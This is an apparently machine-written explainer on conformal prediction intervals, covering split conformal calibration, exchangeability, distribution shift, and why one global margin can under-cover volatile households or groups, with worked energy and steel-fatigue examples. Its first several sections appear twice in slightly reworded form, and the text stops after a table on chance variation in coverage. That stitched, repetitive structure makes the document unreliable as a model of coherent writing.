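# Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift, and why one global margin can mislead about individual units

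## What does a conformal prediction interval promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an interval around a model's forecast so that a chosen share of outcomes falls inside. It works with any forecasting model, from a straight line to a neural network, and does not require the data to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed it over the following years. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) credit split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues.

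Suppose an electricity supplier forecasts that a household will use 12 kilowatt-hours tomorrow. An interval from 8.6 to 15.4 gives an idea of how far off that forecast might be. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and the supplier chooses a target for it in advance. The target is usually written 1 − α, where α is the share of misses the supplier will accept, so α = 0.1 means a target coverage of 90%. If the supplier issues 1,000 such intervals, about 900 of them should contain what the meter later records. The 90% describes the procedure over many uses, not any single interval, which either contains the outcome or misses it.

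### Split conformal prediction, step by step

1. Divide the past data into two parts and fit the forecasting model on the first part only.
2. Run the model on the second part, the calibration data, and compute a nonconformity score for each of its n cases. The score measures how badly the outcome fits the forecast. The commonest choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where x stands for the features of the case, f(x) for the forecast and y for the outcome.
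3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean "round up". This score is the margin.
4. For a new case, accept every value whose score would be no larger than the margin. With absolute errors, that is the interval from f(x) minus the margin to f(x) plus the margin.

Say the supplier picks 19 household-days at random from its records as calibration data. The model's errors on them, in kilowatt-hours and sorted by size, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.4 and 5.0. With α = 0.1, the margin is the error at position ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, which is 3.4. A forecast of 12 becomes the interval from 8.6 to 15.4, and a forecast of 20 becomes 16.6 to 23.4. Every interval is 6.8 wide. A single margin used for every household and every season is a global margin.

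The split in the first step matters because a flexible model can fit its own training data almost perfectly. Errors on those data would come out too small, and so would the margin. (An older variant, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by refitting the model for every candidate outcome, at a far higher computing cost.)

The n + 1 makes a difference in small samples. With ten calibration scores, the plain 90% quantile is the 9th score, and a new score lands at or below it with probability 9/11, or only about 82%. The corrected rule uses the 10th score, since ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, and this raises the probability to 10/11, or about 91%. With 19 scores both rules give position 18, and for large n they hardly differ. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) is one of several papers that use the plain quantile.

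A finite interval also requires a minimum number of scores. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calls a pair of n and α feasible only if the position is no greater than n. With eight scores and α = 0.1, the rule requires the 9th score, which does not exist, so the only interval that keeps the guarantee is infinitely wide. Nine scores are enough for 90% coverage, but 99% coverage requires 99. This minimum is no obstacle when a supplier pools all its customers, but it is when the supplier wants a separate margin for a household with a week of readings.

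Absolute error gives every case an interval of the same width, but other scores let the width vary. One such score divides the absolute error by σ(x), an estimate of how noisy cases like x are. The interval is then f(x) plus or minus the margin times σ(x), so a margin of 2 means ±1 for a steady household with σ = 0.5 and ±6 for an erratic one with σ = 3. Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model that forecasts a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome. Its score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer quantile, positive if the outcome falls outside the two quantiles and negative if it falls inside. A positive margin widens the interval at both ends, and a negative margin narrows it. For a classification model, a common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class, and the result is a set of plausible labels instead of an interval.

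Coverage holds for all of these scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even scores made of random noise give valid coverage, although the resulting sets are useless. A good model and a good score give intervals that are narrower overall and are wider for harder cases.

### Why the ranked score gives 90%

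The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the data would not change their joint distribution. Loosely put, if someone shuffled the 19 calibration cases together with the new one, you could not tell from the cases themselves which was new. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed list. Independence is not necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no variables that disagree three times out of four, with "yes, no" exactly as likely as "no, yes". The two depend on each other, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution. A trend breaks exchangeability. If errors grow month by month, the latest one is more likely than the others to be the largest.

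*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates the rest of the proof in a few lines. The 19 calibration errors, marked on a line, divide it into 20 slots: one below the smallest error, 18 between neighbours and one above the largest. If the new error and the 19 calibration errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it falls in each slot with probability 1/20. The margin is the 18th smallest calibration error, and 18 of the slots lie below it. The new error is therefore no larger than the margin with probability 18/20, which is also the probability that the outcome falls inside the interval.

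In general, the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise it. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the distribution, and it holds for any sample size n with ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ ≤ n.

The probability in this statement is taken over both the calibration data and the test case. It is the long-run fraction of intervals that would contain the outcome if we repeated the whole procedure with 19 new calibration cases and one new test case each time. This average is called marginal coverage, and it is a weaker guarantee than it sounds in two ways.

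The 90% promise is an average over possible calibration sets. Once the supplier has used its 19 errors to set the margin at 3.4, its future coverage is a fixed number, and probably not 90%. For independent draws, Angelopoulos and Bates show that this number follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 19 and α = 0.1, that is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in twelve gives true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, so Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that size as a rule of thumb.

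The other concerns the test case. An average over all households leaves room for one whose outcomes the intervals mostly miss.

### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to set the margin and the data on which the supplier uses it. The rank argument then fails because the new score is no longer equally likely to land in each of the 20 slots. If the new cases are harder to forecast, too many scores land above the margin and coverage falls below the target. Easier cases push coverage above the target, which means the intervals are wider than they need to be.

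Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. An exceptionally cold January is an example if households use as much as they always have at −15 °C, but the calibration data contain hardly any days that cold. If the model predicts poorly in extreme cold, a margin based on mild days will be too small.

The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. For example, if many households install heat pumps, the same temperature will go with higher consumption. This is a harder problem because the old cases are no longer evidence of that link, so giving more weight to the cold days among them does not help.

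Average coverage can also change when the mix of groups changes. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans, with calibration data that are half infants and half adults, in a hospital where 5% of the patients are infants and 95% are adults. If the prediction sets cover 98% of infants and 82% of adults, average coverage is 90% on the calibration data but 82.8% on the hospital's patients, even though coverage within each group is the same. This is formally a covariate shift if age is among the model's inputs and the data within each group are distributed as before, but the remedy may lie in adjusting the groups' margins as much as in reweighting the calibration data.

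## What does a conformal prediction interval promise?

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a model's forecast so that a chosen share of outcomes falls inside. It works with any forecasting model, from a straight line to a neural network, and does not require the data to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed it over the following years. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) credit a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues with split conformal prediction, the most widely used version.

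Suppose an electricity supplier forecasts that a household will use 12 kilowatt-hours tomorrow. An interval from 8.6 to 15.4 kilowatt-hours gives an idea of how far off that forecast might be. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and the supplier chooses a target for it in advance. The target is usually written 1 − α, where α is the share of misses the supplier will accept, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%. If the supplier issues 1,000 such intervals, about 900 of them should contain what the meter later records. The 90% describes the procedure over many uses, since any single interval either contains the outcome or misses it.

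### Split conformal prediction, step by step

1. Divide the past data into two parts and fit the forecasting model on the first part only.
2. Run the model on the second part, the calibration data, and compute a nonconformity score for each of its n cases. The score measures how badly the outcome fits the forecast. The commonest choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where x stands for the features of the case, f(x) for the forecast and y for the outcome.
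3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean "round up". This score is the margin.
4. For a new case, accept every value whose score would be no larger than the margin. With absolute errors, that is the interval from f(x) minus the margin to f(x) plus the margin.

Say the supplier picks 19 household-days at random from its records as calibration data. The model's errors on them, in kilowatt-hours and sorted by size, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.4 and 5.0. With α = 0.1, the margin is the error at position ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, which is 3.4. A forecast of 12 therefore becomes the interval from 8.6 to 15.4, and a forecast of 20 becomes 16.6 to 23.4. Every interval is 6.8 wide. A single margin used for every household and every season is called a global margin.

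The split in the first step matters because a flexible model can fit its own training data almost perfectly. Errors on those data would come out too small, and so would the margin. (Another variant, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by refitting the model for every candidate outcome, at a far higher computing cost.)

The n + 1 matters in small samples. With ten calibration scores, the plain 90% quantile is the 9th score, and a new score lands at or below it with probability 9/11, or only 82%. The corrected position is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, which raises the probability to 10/11, or 91%. Some papers nevertheless use the plain quantile, including *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). Both rules give position 18 for 19 scores, and they hardly differ for large n.

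A finite interval with this guarantee also requires a minimum number of scores. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calls a pair of n and α feasible only if the position is no greater than n. With eight scores and α = 0.1, the position is 9, so only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee. Nine scores are enough for 90% coverage, but 99% coverage requires 99. A supplier that pools all its customers can meet this minimum, but it becomes an obstacle when the supplier wants a separate margin for a household with a week of readings.

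Absolute error gives every case the same width, but other scores can let the width vary. One such score divides the absolute error by σ(x), an estimate of how noisy cases like x are. The interval is then f(x) plus or minus the margin times σ(x), so a margin of 2 means ±1 for a steady household with σ = 0.5 and ±6 for an erratic one with σ = 3. Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model that forecasts a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome. Its score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer quantile, counted as negative if the outcome falls between the two. The margin then moves both quantiles outwards if it is positive and inwards if it is negative. For a classification model, a common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class, and the result is a set of plausible labels instead of an interval.

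Coverage holds for all of these scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even scores made of random noise give valid coverage, though the prediction sets are useless. A good model and a good score give narrower intervals whose width varies with the difficulty of the case.

### Why the ranked score gives 90%

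The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the data would not change their joint distribution. Roughly, if someone shuffled the 19 calibration cases together with the new one, no one could tell from the cases themselves which was new. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed list. Exchangeable data need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no variables that disagree three times out of four, with "yes, no" as likely as "no, yes". The variables depend on each other, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A trend breaks exchangeability because, if errors grow month by month, the latest one is more likely than the others to be the largest.

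*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates the proof in a few lines. Marked on a line, the 19 calibration errors divide it into 20 slots: one below the smallest error, 18 between neighbours and one above the largest. If the 19 errors and the new score are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it lands in each slot with probability 1/20. The margin is the 18th smallest error and has 18 slots below it, so the new score is no larger than the margin with probability 18/20. The outcome falls inside the interval exactly when this happens, so the interval contains the outcome with the same probability.

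In general the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise the probability. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the distribution.

The coverage probability is taken over both the calibration data and the test case. It is the share of intervals that would contain the outcome if we repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with 19 new calibration cases and one new test case. This is called marginal coverage, and it does not guarantee the same coverage for a particular calibration set or type of test case.

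Once the supplier has settled on 3.4 from its 19 errors, its coverage is fixed, and probably not at 90%. For independent draws, Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage across calibration sets as Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 19 and α = 0.1 that is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in twelve leaves the supplier with true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why they suggest that size as a rule of thumb. However much calibration data there is, coverage is still an average over test cases, so it can be 90% across all households while the intervals miss most of the outcomes for one of them.

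### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that set the margin and the data on which the supplier uses it. The rank argument then fails because the new score is no longer equally likely to land in each of the 20 slots. Coverage falls below the target if the new cases are harder to forecast, because too many scores land above the margin. If they are easier, coverage exceeds the target and the intervals are wider than necessary.

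In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. An exceptionally cold January is an example if households use as much at −15 °C as they always have at that temperature, but the calibration data contain hardly any such days. If the model predicts poorly in extreme cold, a margin calibrated on mild days will be too small.

The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. If many households install heat pumps, for example, the same temperature goes with higher consumption than before. This is harder to handle because the old cases are no longer good evidence of how outcomes depend on inputs, so giving more weight to the cold days among them does not help.

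Coverage can also change when the mix of groups changes. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its calibration data are half infants and half adults, but 5% of the patients are infants and 95% are adults. Suppose the prediction sets cover 98% of infants and 82% of adults. Average coverage is then 90% on the calibration mix but 82.8% on the real patients, even though coverage within each group is the same. If age is among the model's inputs and each group behaves as before, this is formally a case of covariate shift. Counting each infant's score 0.1 times and each adult's 1.9 times when ranking corrects for the shift by making the calibration data match the patients, but this requires knowing those weights.

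In practice, the common case is slow drift of unknown form. Angelopoulos and Bates quote a bound on how much coverage drift can remove when cases are independent. Let ε be the total variation distance between a calibration case and the test case, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that their distributions give to any one event. If ε is the same for all calibration cases and all have equal weight, coverage falls short of the target by less than 2ε. With ε = 0.02, the supplier's coverage falls short by under 4 percentage points. With ε = 0.3, the bound allows coverage to drop to about 30%, which is hardly a guarantee, and nobody knows ε in advance.

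### Forecasting in sequence

So far the supplier has calibrated once and then kept the margin fixed. In the online setting, the supplier makes forecasts one after another. At each time t it sees the features of the next case, issues an interval, and then learns the true outcome, which is called the feedback. Before time t + 1 it may revise the margin, the model or both.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the whole sequence is exchangeable, full conformal prediction uses all past cases at every step, and no scores tie, then misses at different times are independent, so the share of hits converges to 1 − α in the long run. The ranks of the scores can also be used to test exchangeability. New scores that keep ranking near the top are evidence against it, and one can combine the ranks into a running statistic that, for exchangeable data, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

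The distribution of many sequences changes over time. Gibbs and Candès mention financial markets, which can change abruptly after new legislation or a major world event, and models that are used in new settings after their release. Past ranks are a poor guide after such a change, but the feedback still shows whether the last interval was wide enough. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit.

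Revising a margin requires measuring how wrong it was, usually with the pinball loss. For a margin q, a score s and a level τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 × (s − q) if the score exceeds the margin and 0.1 × (q − s) if it does not. A margin that is too small by 2 has a loss of 1.8, compared with 0.2 for one that is too large by 2. Summed over the supplier's 19 errors, the loss is 5.25 for a margin of 2.9, 5.20 for 3.4 and 6.64 for 5.0. The lowest possible total is at 3.4, which is also the 18th error chosen earlier by ranking.

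Raising the margin slightly reduces the pinball loss at level 0.9 by 0.9 times the increase for each score above the margin, and adds 0.1 times the increase for each score below it. These effects balance when nine times as many scores lie below the margin as above it, so the expected loss is smallest at the 90% quantile of the scores. A method can therefore look for the right margin by taking a small step towards lower loss each time a new score arrives, without sorting the whole record again.

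## How can coverage be right on average and wrong for a particular unit?

Average coverage of 90% fixes the total number of misses, but not how they are distributed among units. Suppose the supplier forecasts the daily consumption of 100 households, and the errors for each household are normally distributed around zero. The standard deviation is 1 kilowatt-hour for 90 steady households and 3 kilowatt-hours for 10 volatile ones, where people charge electric cars at irregular times. Suppose also that the supplier has enough calibration data to make sampling error in the margin negligible.

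A margin q covers a share 2Φ(q/σ) − 1 of normal errors with standard deviation σ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The global margin for 90% coverage therefore solves

0.9 × [2Φ(q) − 1] + 0.1 × [2Φ(q/3) − 1] = 0.9,

which gives q ≈ 1.93. That is 1.93 standard deviations for a steady household but only 0.64 for a volatile one. In 100 days the supplier issues 10,000 intervals and about 1,000 of them miss, as promised. Some 520 of those misses fall on the ten volatile households.

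Each household gets 90% coverage if its margin is 1.645 times its own standard deviation.

| | 90 steady households | 10 volatile households | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global margin | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Coverage | 95% | 48% | 90% |
| Separate margins | 1.645 | 4.93 | 1.97 on average |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The separate margins increase the average interval width by only 2%. The volatile households need wider intervals, but the steady households' intervals were wider than necessary, and narrowing them offsets most of the increase.

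Choosing the narrowest intervals on average still leaves volatile households under-covered. Of all pairs of margins with 90% overall coverage, the pair with the smallest average is about 1.78 for steady households and 2.96 for volatile ones, which covers 92% and 68% of their outcomes, respectively. Starting from equal coverage, adding 0.1 to a volatile household's margin captures only a third as many additional outcomes as adding 0.1 to a steady household's. A supplier that judges methods by overall coverage and average width will therefore prefer one that under-covers volatile households.

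The same arithmetic applies to periods. For example, one household might have 900 calm days, when the errors have a standard deviation of 1, followed by 100 turbulent days, when the standard deviation is 3. A margin of 1.93 covers 90% of the 1,000 days. It misses on 48 of the calm days and 52 of the turbulent ones, so the interval is wrong on about half the days for more than three months.

### How a shift creates or worsens the gap

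The margin of 1.93 depends on the calibration data containing turbulent days in the right proportion. If the supplier calibrated during the calm period, its margin would be 1.645. Coverage would then be 90% until the turbulence began and 42% afterwards.

A change in the mix of units can lower average coverage even when coverage for each kind of unit stays the same. If 30 of the 100 households are volatile instead of 10, the margin of 1.93 covers 81% of outcomes overall. The supplier can recalibrate on the new mix, which raises the global margin to 2.95 and brings the average back to 90%, but coverage is then 99.7% for steady households and 67% for volatile ones. Separate margins of 1.645 for steady households and 4.93 for volatile ones need no adjustment after this shift, and their average of 2.63 per side is narrower than the new global margin.

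Separate margins do not help when a unit changes. Suppose one steady household buys an electric car, and the standard deviation of its errors grows from 1 to 3. Its coverage drops from 95% to 48% under the global margin, and from 90% to 42% under its own margin, set before the change. Overall coverage under the global margin falls by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to notice.

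A shift can change individual units without changing the overall distribution of errors. If ten steady households become volatile while the ten volatile ones settle down, the pooled errors are distributed as before and the global margin still covers 90% overall, but coverage for the ten newly volatile households has halved. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, point out more generally that existing corrections for shift mainly align the overall distributions of scores, which is enough for marginal coverage but does not control coverage at individual inputs. They bound the loss of coverage at an input by the distance between the distributions of outcomes at that input before and after the shift, so a comparison of pooled errors can miss the change that affects coverage there.

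### Why no method can promise 90% at every input

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the doctor's ranges have 95% marginal coverage, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Conditional coverage is a stronger requirement that rules this out, because the ranges must have 95% coverage for every exact combination of age, family history, symptoms and whatever else the doctor records.

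No method can guarantee this for all distributions with intervals of useful width. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved it for inputs they call non-atoms. Roughly, a non-atom is an exact combination of features that has zero probability of recurring, which is normal when features such as temperature vary continuously. Their argument, illustrated below with numbers for the electricity supplier, compares two populations that we cannot tell apart from the data.

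1. Pick one exact input and draw a neighbourhood around it so small that a new case falls inside with probability 1 in 100,000. A supplier with 1,000 past cases then has a 99% chance of having none from that neighbourhood.
2. Imagine a second population that is identical except inside the neighbourhood, where consumption is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Covering 90% of outcomes there takes intervals with an average length of at least 900.
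3. Data sets with no case from the neighbourhood are equally likely under both populations, and the method returns the same intervals for the same data. The average length in the original population must therefore be at least 890, since the remaining 1% of data sets can account for at most 10 of the 900.
4. The figure of 1,000 was arbitrary. With a million in its place, the average length must be at least 890,000, so no finite length is enough.

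As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method with this guarantee gives intervals of infinite expected length at almost every non-atom (an input value with zero probability), whatever the distribution. A method can meet the requirement only uselessly, for example by returning the whole number line nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility differently, by treating coverage at every input as marginal coverage over a different class of distributions.

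The proof depends on requiring the guarantee to hold for all distributions. Few engineers would believe in the second population, and a forecaster can rule it out by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Under smoothness conditions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the target at every input as the data grow, but progress can be slow. For one class of smooth distributions, they show that the worst-case error of any method shrinks no faster than (log n / n)^(1/(d+3)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. Going from 1,000 cases to a million lowers that limit by a factor of 4.7 with one feature, but only 1.6 with ten.

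A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Raising marginal coverage to 1 − αδ can meet it, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most a share α of its cases. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this means 99% coverage overall. Among the 100 households, the global margin would rise to 4.93, two and a half times the average of the separate margins. Barber and colleagues prove that when no exact input recurs, no method can do essentially better. The requirement applies to any large enough subgroup, including scattered inputs with nothing in common, and past data cannot show which of these subgroups have coverage below 90%.

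### What remains possible

The solution is to limit the subgroups in advance. A doctor might name a few, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, or ask for coverage among patients similar to the current one. For groups of similar patients, Barber and colleagues compute a margin from the calibration cases in each group that is large enough and contains the new case, then use the largest of these margins.

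Local coverage in this sense is possible, but it takes a lot of data, and more when the family of subgroups is more flexible. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. For ball-shaped neighbourhoods it is d + 1, where d is the number of features. The method gives intervals close to the best of their kind if the dimension is small compared with δn/log²n, where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the smallest share of the population a neighbourhood may hold. With ten features the dimension is 11. If neighbourhoods must hold at least a tenth of the population, δn/log²n is only about 12 with 10,000 calibration cases and about 75 with 100,000.

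The impossibility result also does not apply to a household that the supplier forecasts every day. Its exact temperature and consumption may never recur, but its past errors are still evidence about its future ones because the supplier observes it repeatedly. Lei and Wasserman make the same point about any region of inputs with positive probability, since such a region yields repeated observations. The supplier can therefore aim for 90% coverage for household 37, averaged over its days, as long as those days are exchangeable, but it still cannot promise 90% for that household at exactly 3.72 °C.

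Repeated measurements can also support a stronger guarantee across units. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) constructs prediction sets with second-moment coverage, a guarantee on the average squared miss rate. Squaring gives more weight to badly covered units. If all 100 households have a miss rate of 10%, the average square is 0.010. Under the global margin of 1.93, the average miss rate is also 10%, but the average square is about 0.030. In the paper's simulations, the guarantee led to uniformly small miss rates. It made the sets wider when the fitted model was poorly calibrated, but only slightly wider when the model was accurate.

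### Separate margins for separate groups

The simplest way to get coverage by group is to run split conformal prediction separately on each group. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to work by Vovk and his collaborators in 2003 and 2005. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) develops a version for split conformal prediction and recommends aiming for approximate coverage at each input, since exact coverage usually can't be achieved.

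The supplier assigns each household to exactly one group without using the calibration outcomes. For a group g with n_g calibration cases, the margin is the ⌈(n_g+1)(1−α)⌉th smallest of that group's calibration errors. If the group's calibration and test cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the rank argument applies within the group, and coverage there lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n_g+1). Overlapping groups need other methods, because a case in two groups would have two margins.

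*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a US survey of medical spending with 15,656 people. It predicted the logarithm of a score for the use of medical services, with a target coverage of 90%, and averaged the results over 40 random splits. With one calibration for everyone, coverage was 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people, and all intervals had an average length of 2.907. Calibrating each group separately gave coverage of 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people, with average lengths of 2.738 and 3.150 respectively. Weighted by group size, the average length hardly changed.

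Training one neural network on everyone and calibrating it by group gave slightly shorter intervals than training a network for each group, so the groups did not need separate forecasting models. Conformalized quantile regression came close to equal coverage even with a single calibration, at 90.5% and 89.4%, because its intervals already varied in width. But only calibration by group guarantees equal coverage.

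The method's coverage is less reliable when groups are small. If the supplier divides 1,000 calibration cases evenly among 100 households, each household has ten, and its margin for 90% coverage is the largest of its ten errors. Across repeated calibrations, the true coverage of such a margin has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a margin from all 1,000 cases. If repeated readings from one engine or household depend on one another, they may also carry less information than the same number of independent readings.

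*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* gives an example where separate margins for each group did not help. The study predicted answers on a five-point scale about the expected impact of AI, using 4,591 respondents to a US survey. It divided them by race and education into 12 groups with between 32 and 355 calibration cases each. For the best model with a single margin, the coverage gap between the best- and worst-covered groups in each split averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random splits. Separate margins increased the average gap to 14.7 points and the average prediction set from 3.240 to 3.275 answers. Part of both gaps is due to chance, since the smallest groups also have few test cases.

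Separate margins did help the worst-covered group, Black respondents with a college degree, whose average coverage rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. But this group had only 45 calibration cases, and its prediction sets grew by 0.44 answers. The study also tested a weighted average of each group's own margin and the global one. The group's own margin had a weight of n_g/(n_g + 50), where n_g is the group's number of calibration cases, so the weight was 39% for the smallest group and 88% for the largest. This brought the gap to 13.3 points, barely better than one margin for all, and the weighted average has no formal guarantee because the rank argument doesn't apply to it.

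### Steel fatigue

Separate margins worked better in a study of steel, where the groups differed more in how hard they were to predict. In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, Boruah (2026) used 437 steel samples from a Japanese materials database. Fatigue strength is the stress a steel can withstand under repeated loading, and in these samples it ranged from 225 to 1,190 megapascals (MPa). An ensemble of decision trees predicted it from 25 features of the steel's composition and processing.

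Boruah repeated the experiment on 50 random splits, each with about 87 calibration cases and 87 test cases, and compared seven ways of making 90% intervals. To check coverage locally, she divided the steels into quartiles by predicted strength, using cut points from the training data. The table compares a global margin, a margin scaled by a second model's estimate of the likely error, and a separate margin for each quartile. Widths are for the whole interval, in MPa.

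| Predicted strength | Global margin: coverage | Width | Scaled margin: coverage | Width | Separate margins: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quartile | 97.9% | 97.9 | 90.7% | 72.2 | 92.8% | 72.7 |
| Second | 97.4% | 97.9 | 94.0% | 64.6 | 93.9% | 73.8 |
| Third | 96.6% | 97.9 | 90.1% | 69.6 | 91.7% | 73.3 |
| Highest quartile | 75.8% | 97.9 | 87.2% | 169.5 | 93.5% | 200.5 |
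| All | 91.8% | 97.9 | 90.6% | 95.0 | 93.0% | 106.5 |

The global margin met its target overall but missed almost a quarter of outcomes in the strongest quartile of steels, where Boruah notes that design margins are tightest. The model's errors varied more in that quartile, with a standard deviation about 2.7 times that of the other three quartiles combined, close to the factor of 3 between the two kinds of household. Its average error there was −0.1 MPa, so it was not systematically too high or too low.

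The scaled margin removed most of the gap and slightly reduced the average width. Separate margins kept coverage in every quartile between 91.7% and 93.9%, but their intervals were 12% wider on average than the scaled ones. Conformalized quantile regression did worse than in the medical survey, with 81.6% coverage in the highest quartile and an average width of 200.3 MPa. Its quantile forecasts were poor, covering 76.5% of outcomes before calibration. A single correction for all steels could not fix errors that differed between quartiles.

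Boruah cautions that the separate margins were set at a higher quantile of the errors than the others. Each quartile had only about 22 calibration cases, so the rule for small samples selected the 95.4% quantile, compared with the 92.0% quantile for all 87 cases together. She attributes the coverage above 90% and part of the extra width to this. Expected coverage differs by less than the quantiles do. A new case's error is no larger than the 21st smallest of 22 errors with probability 21/23, or 91.3%, and no larger than the 80th smallest of 87 with probability 80/88, or 90.9%. Rounding matters more for some group sizes, since expected coverage is exactly 90% with 19 cases and 94.7% with 18.

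The guarantee also applies only to the quartiles Boruah defined. Every steel in the highest quartile still gets the same margin, so coverage can again be too high for some steels and too low for others.

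## How can one tell an under-covered unit from an unlucky one?

Suppose the supplier checks household 37 after 100 days and finds that 84 outcomes fell inside their intervals. The household's true coverage may be about 84%, which would mean its margin is too small, or it may be 90% and the household was unlucky. The supplier can start by calculating how often a household with 90% coverage would have 84 or fewer outcomes inside their intervals.

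### How much coverage varies by chance

If outcomes are independent and each falls inside its interval with probability 0.9, the number of hits in m outcomes has a binomial distribution. Observed coverage then has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/m), which is 0.03 for m = 100. Household 37's observed coverage is two standard deviations below the target. A household with true coverage of 90% has a 4% chance of 16 or more misses in 100 days, so the supplier would have some grounds for suspicion if household 37 were its only customer.

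But if all 100 customers had 90% true coverage, about four would still look this bad by chance. Measured tail coverage, the average coverage of the worst-covered tenth of units, would therefore be below 90% even though no customer was under-covered. The lowest tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so the ten unluckiest customers would average about 0.9 − 1.755 × 0.03 = 0.847, or 84.7%. The exact binomial figure is 84.5%, because the number of misses is slightly skewed. In the table below, every unit has a true coverage of 90%.

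| Outcomes per unit | Standard deviation | Worst tenth of units | Worst of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 82.1% | 78.1% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84.5% | 81.8% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.6% | 86.5% |

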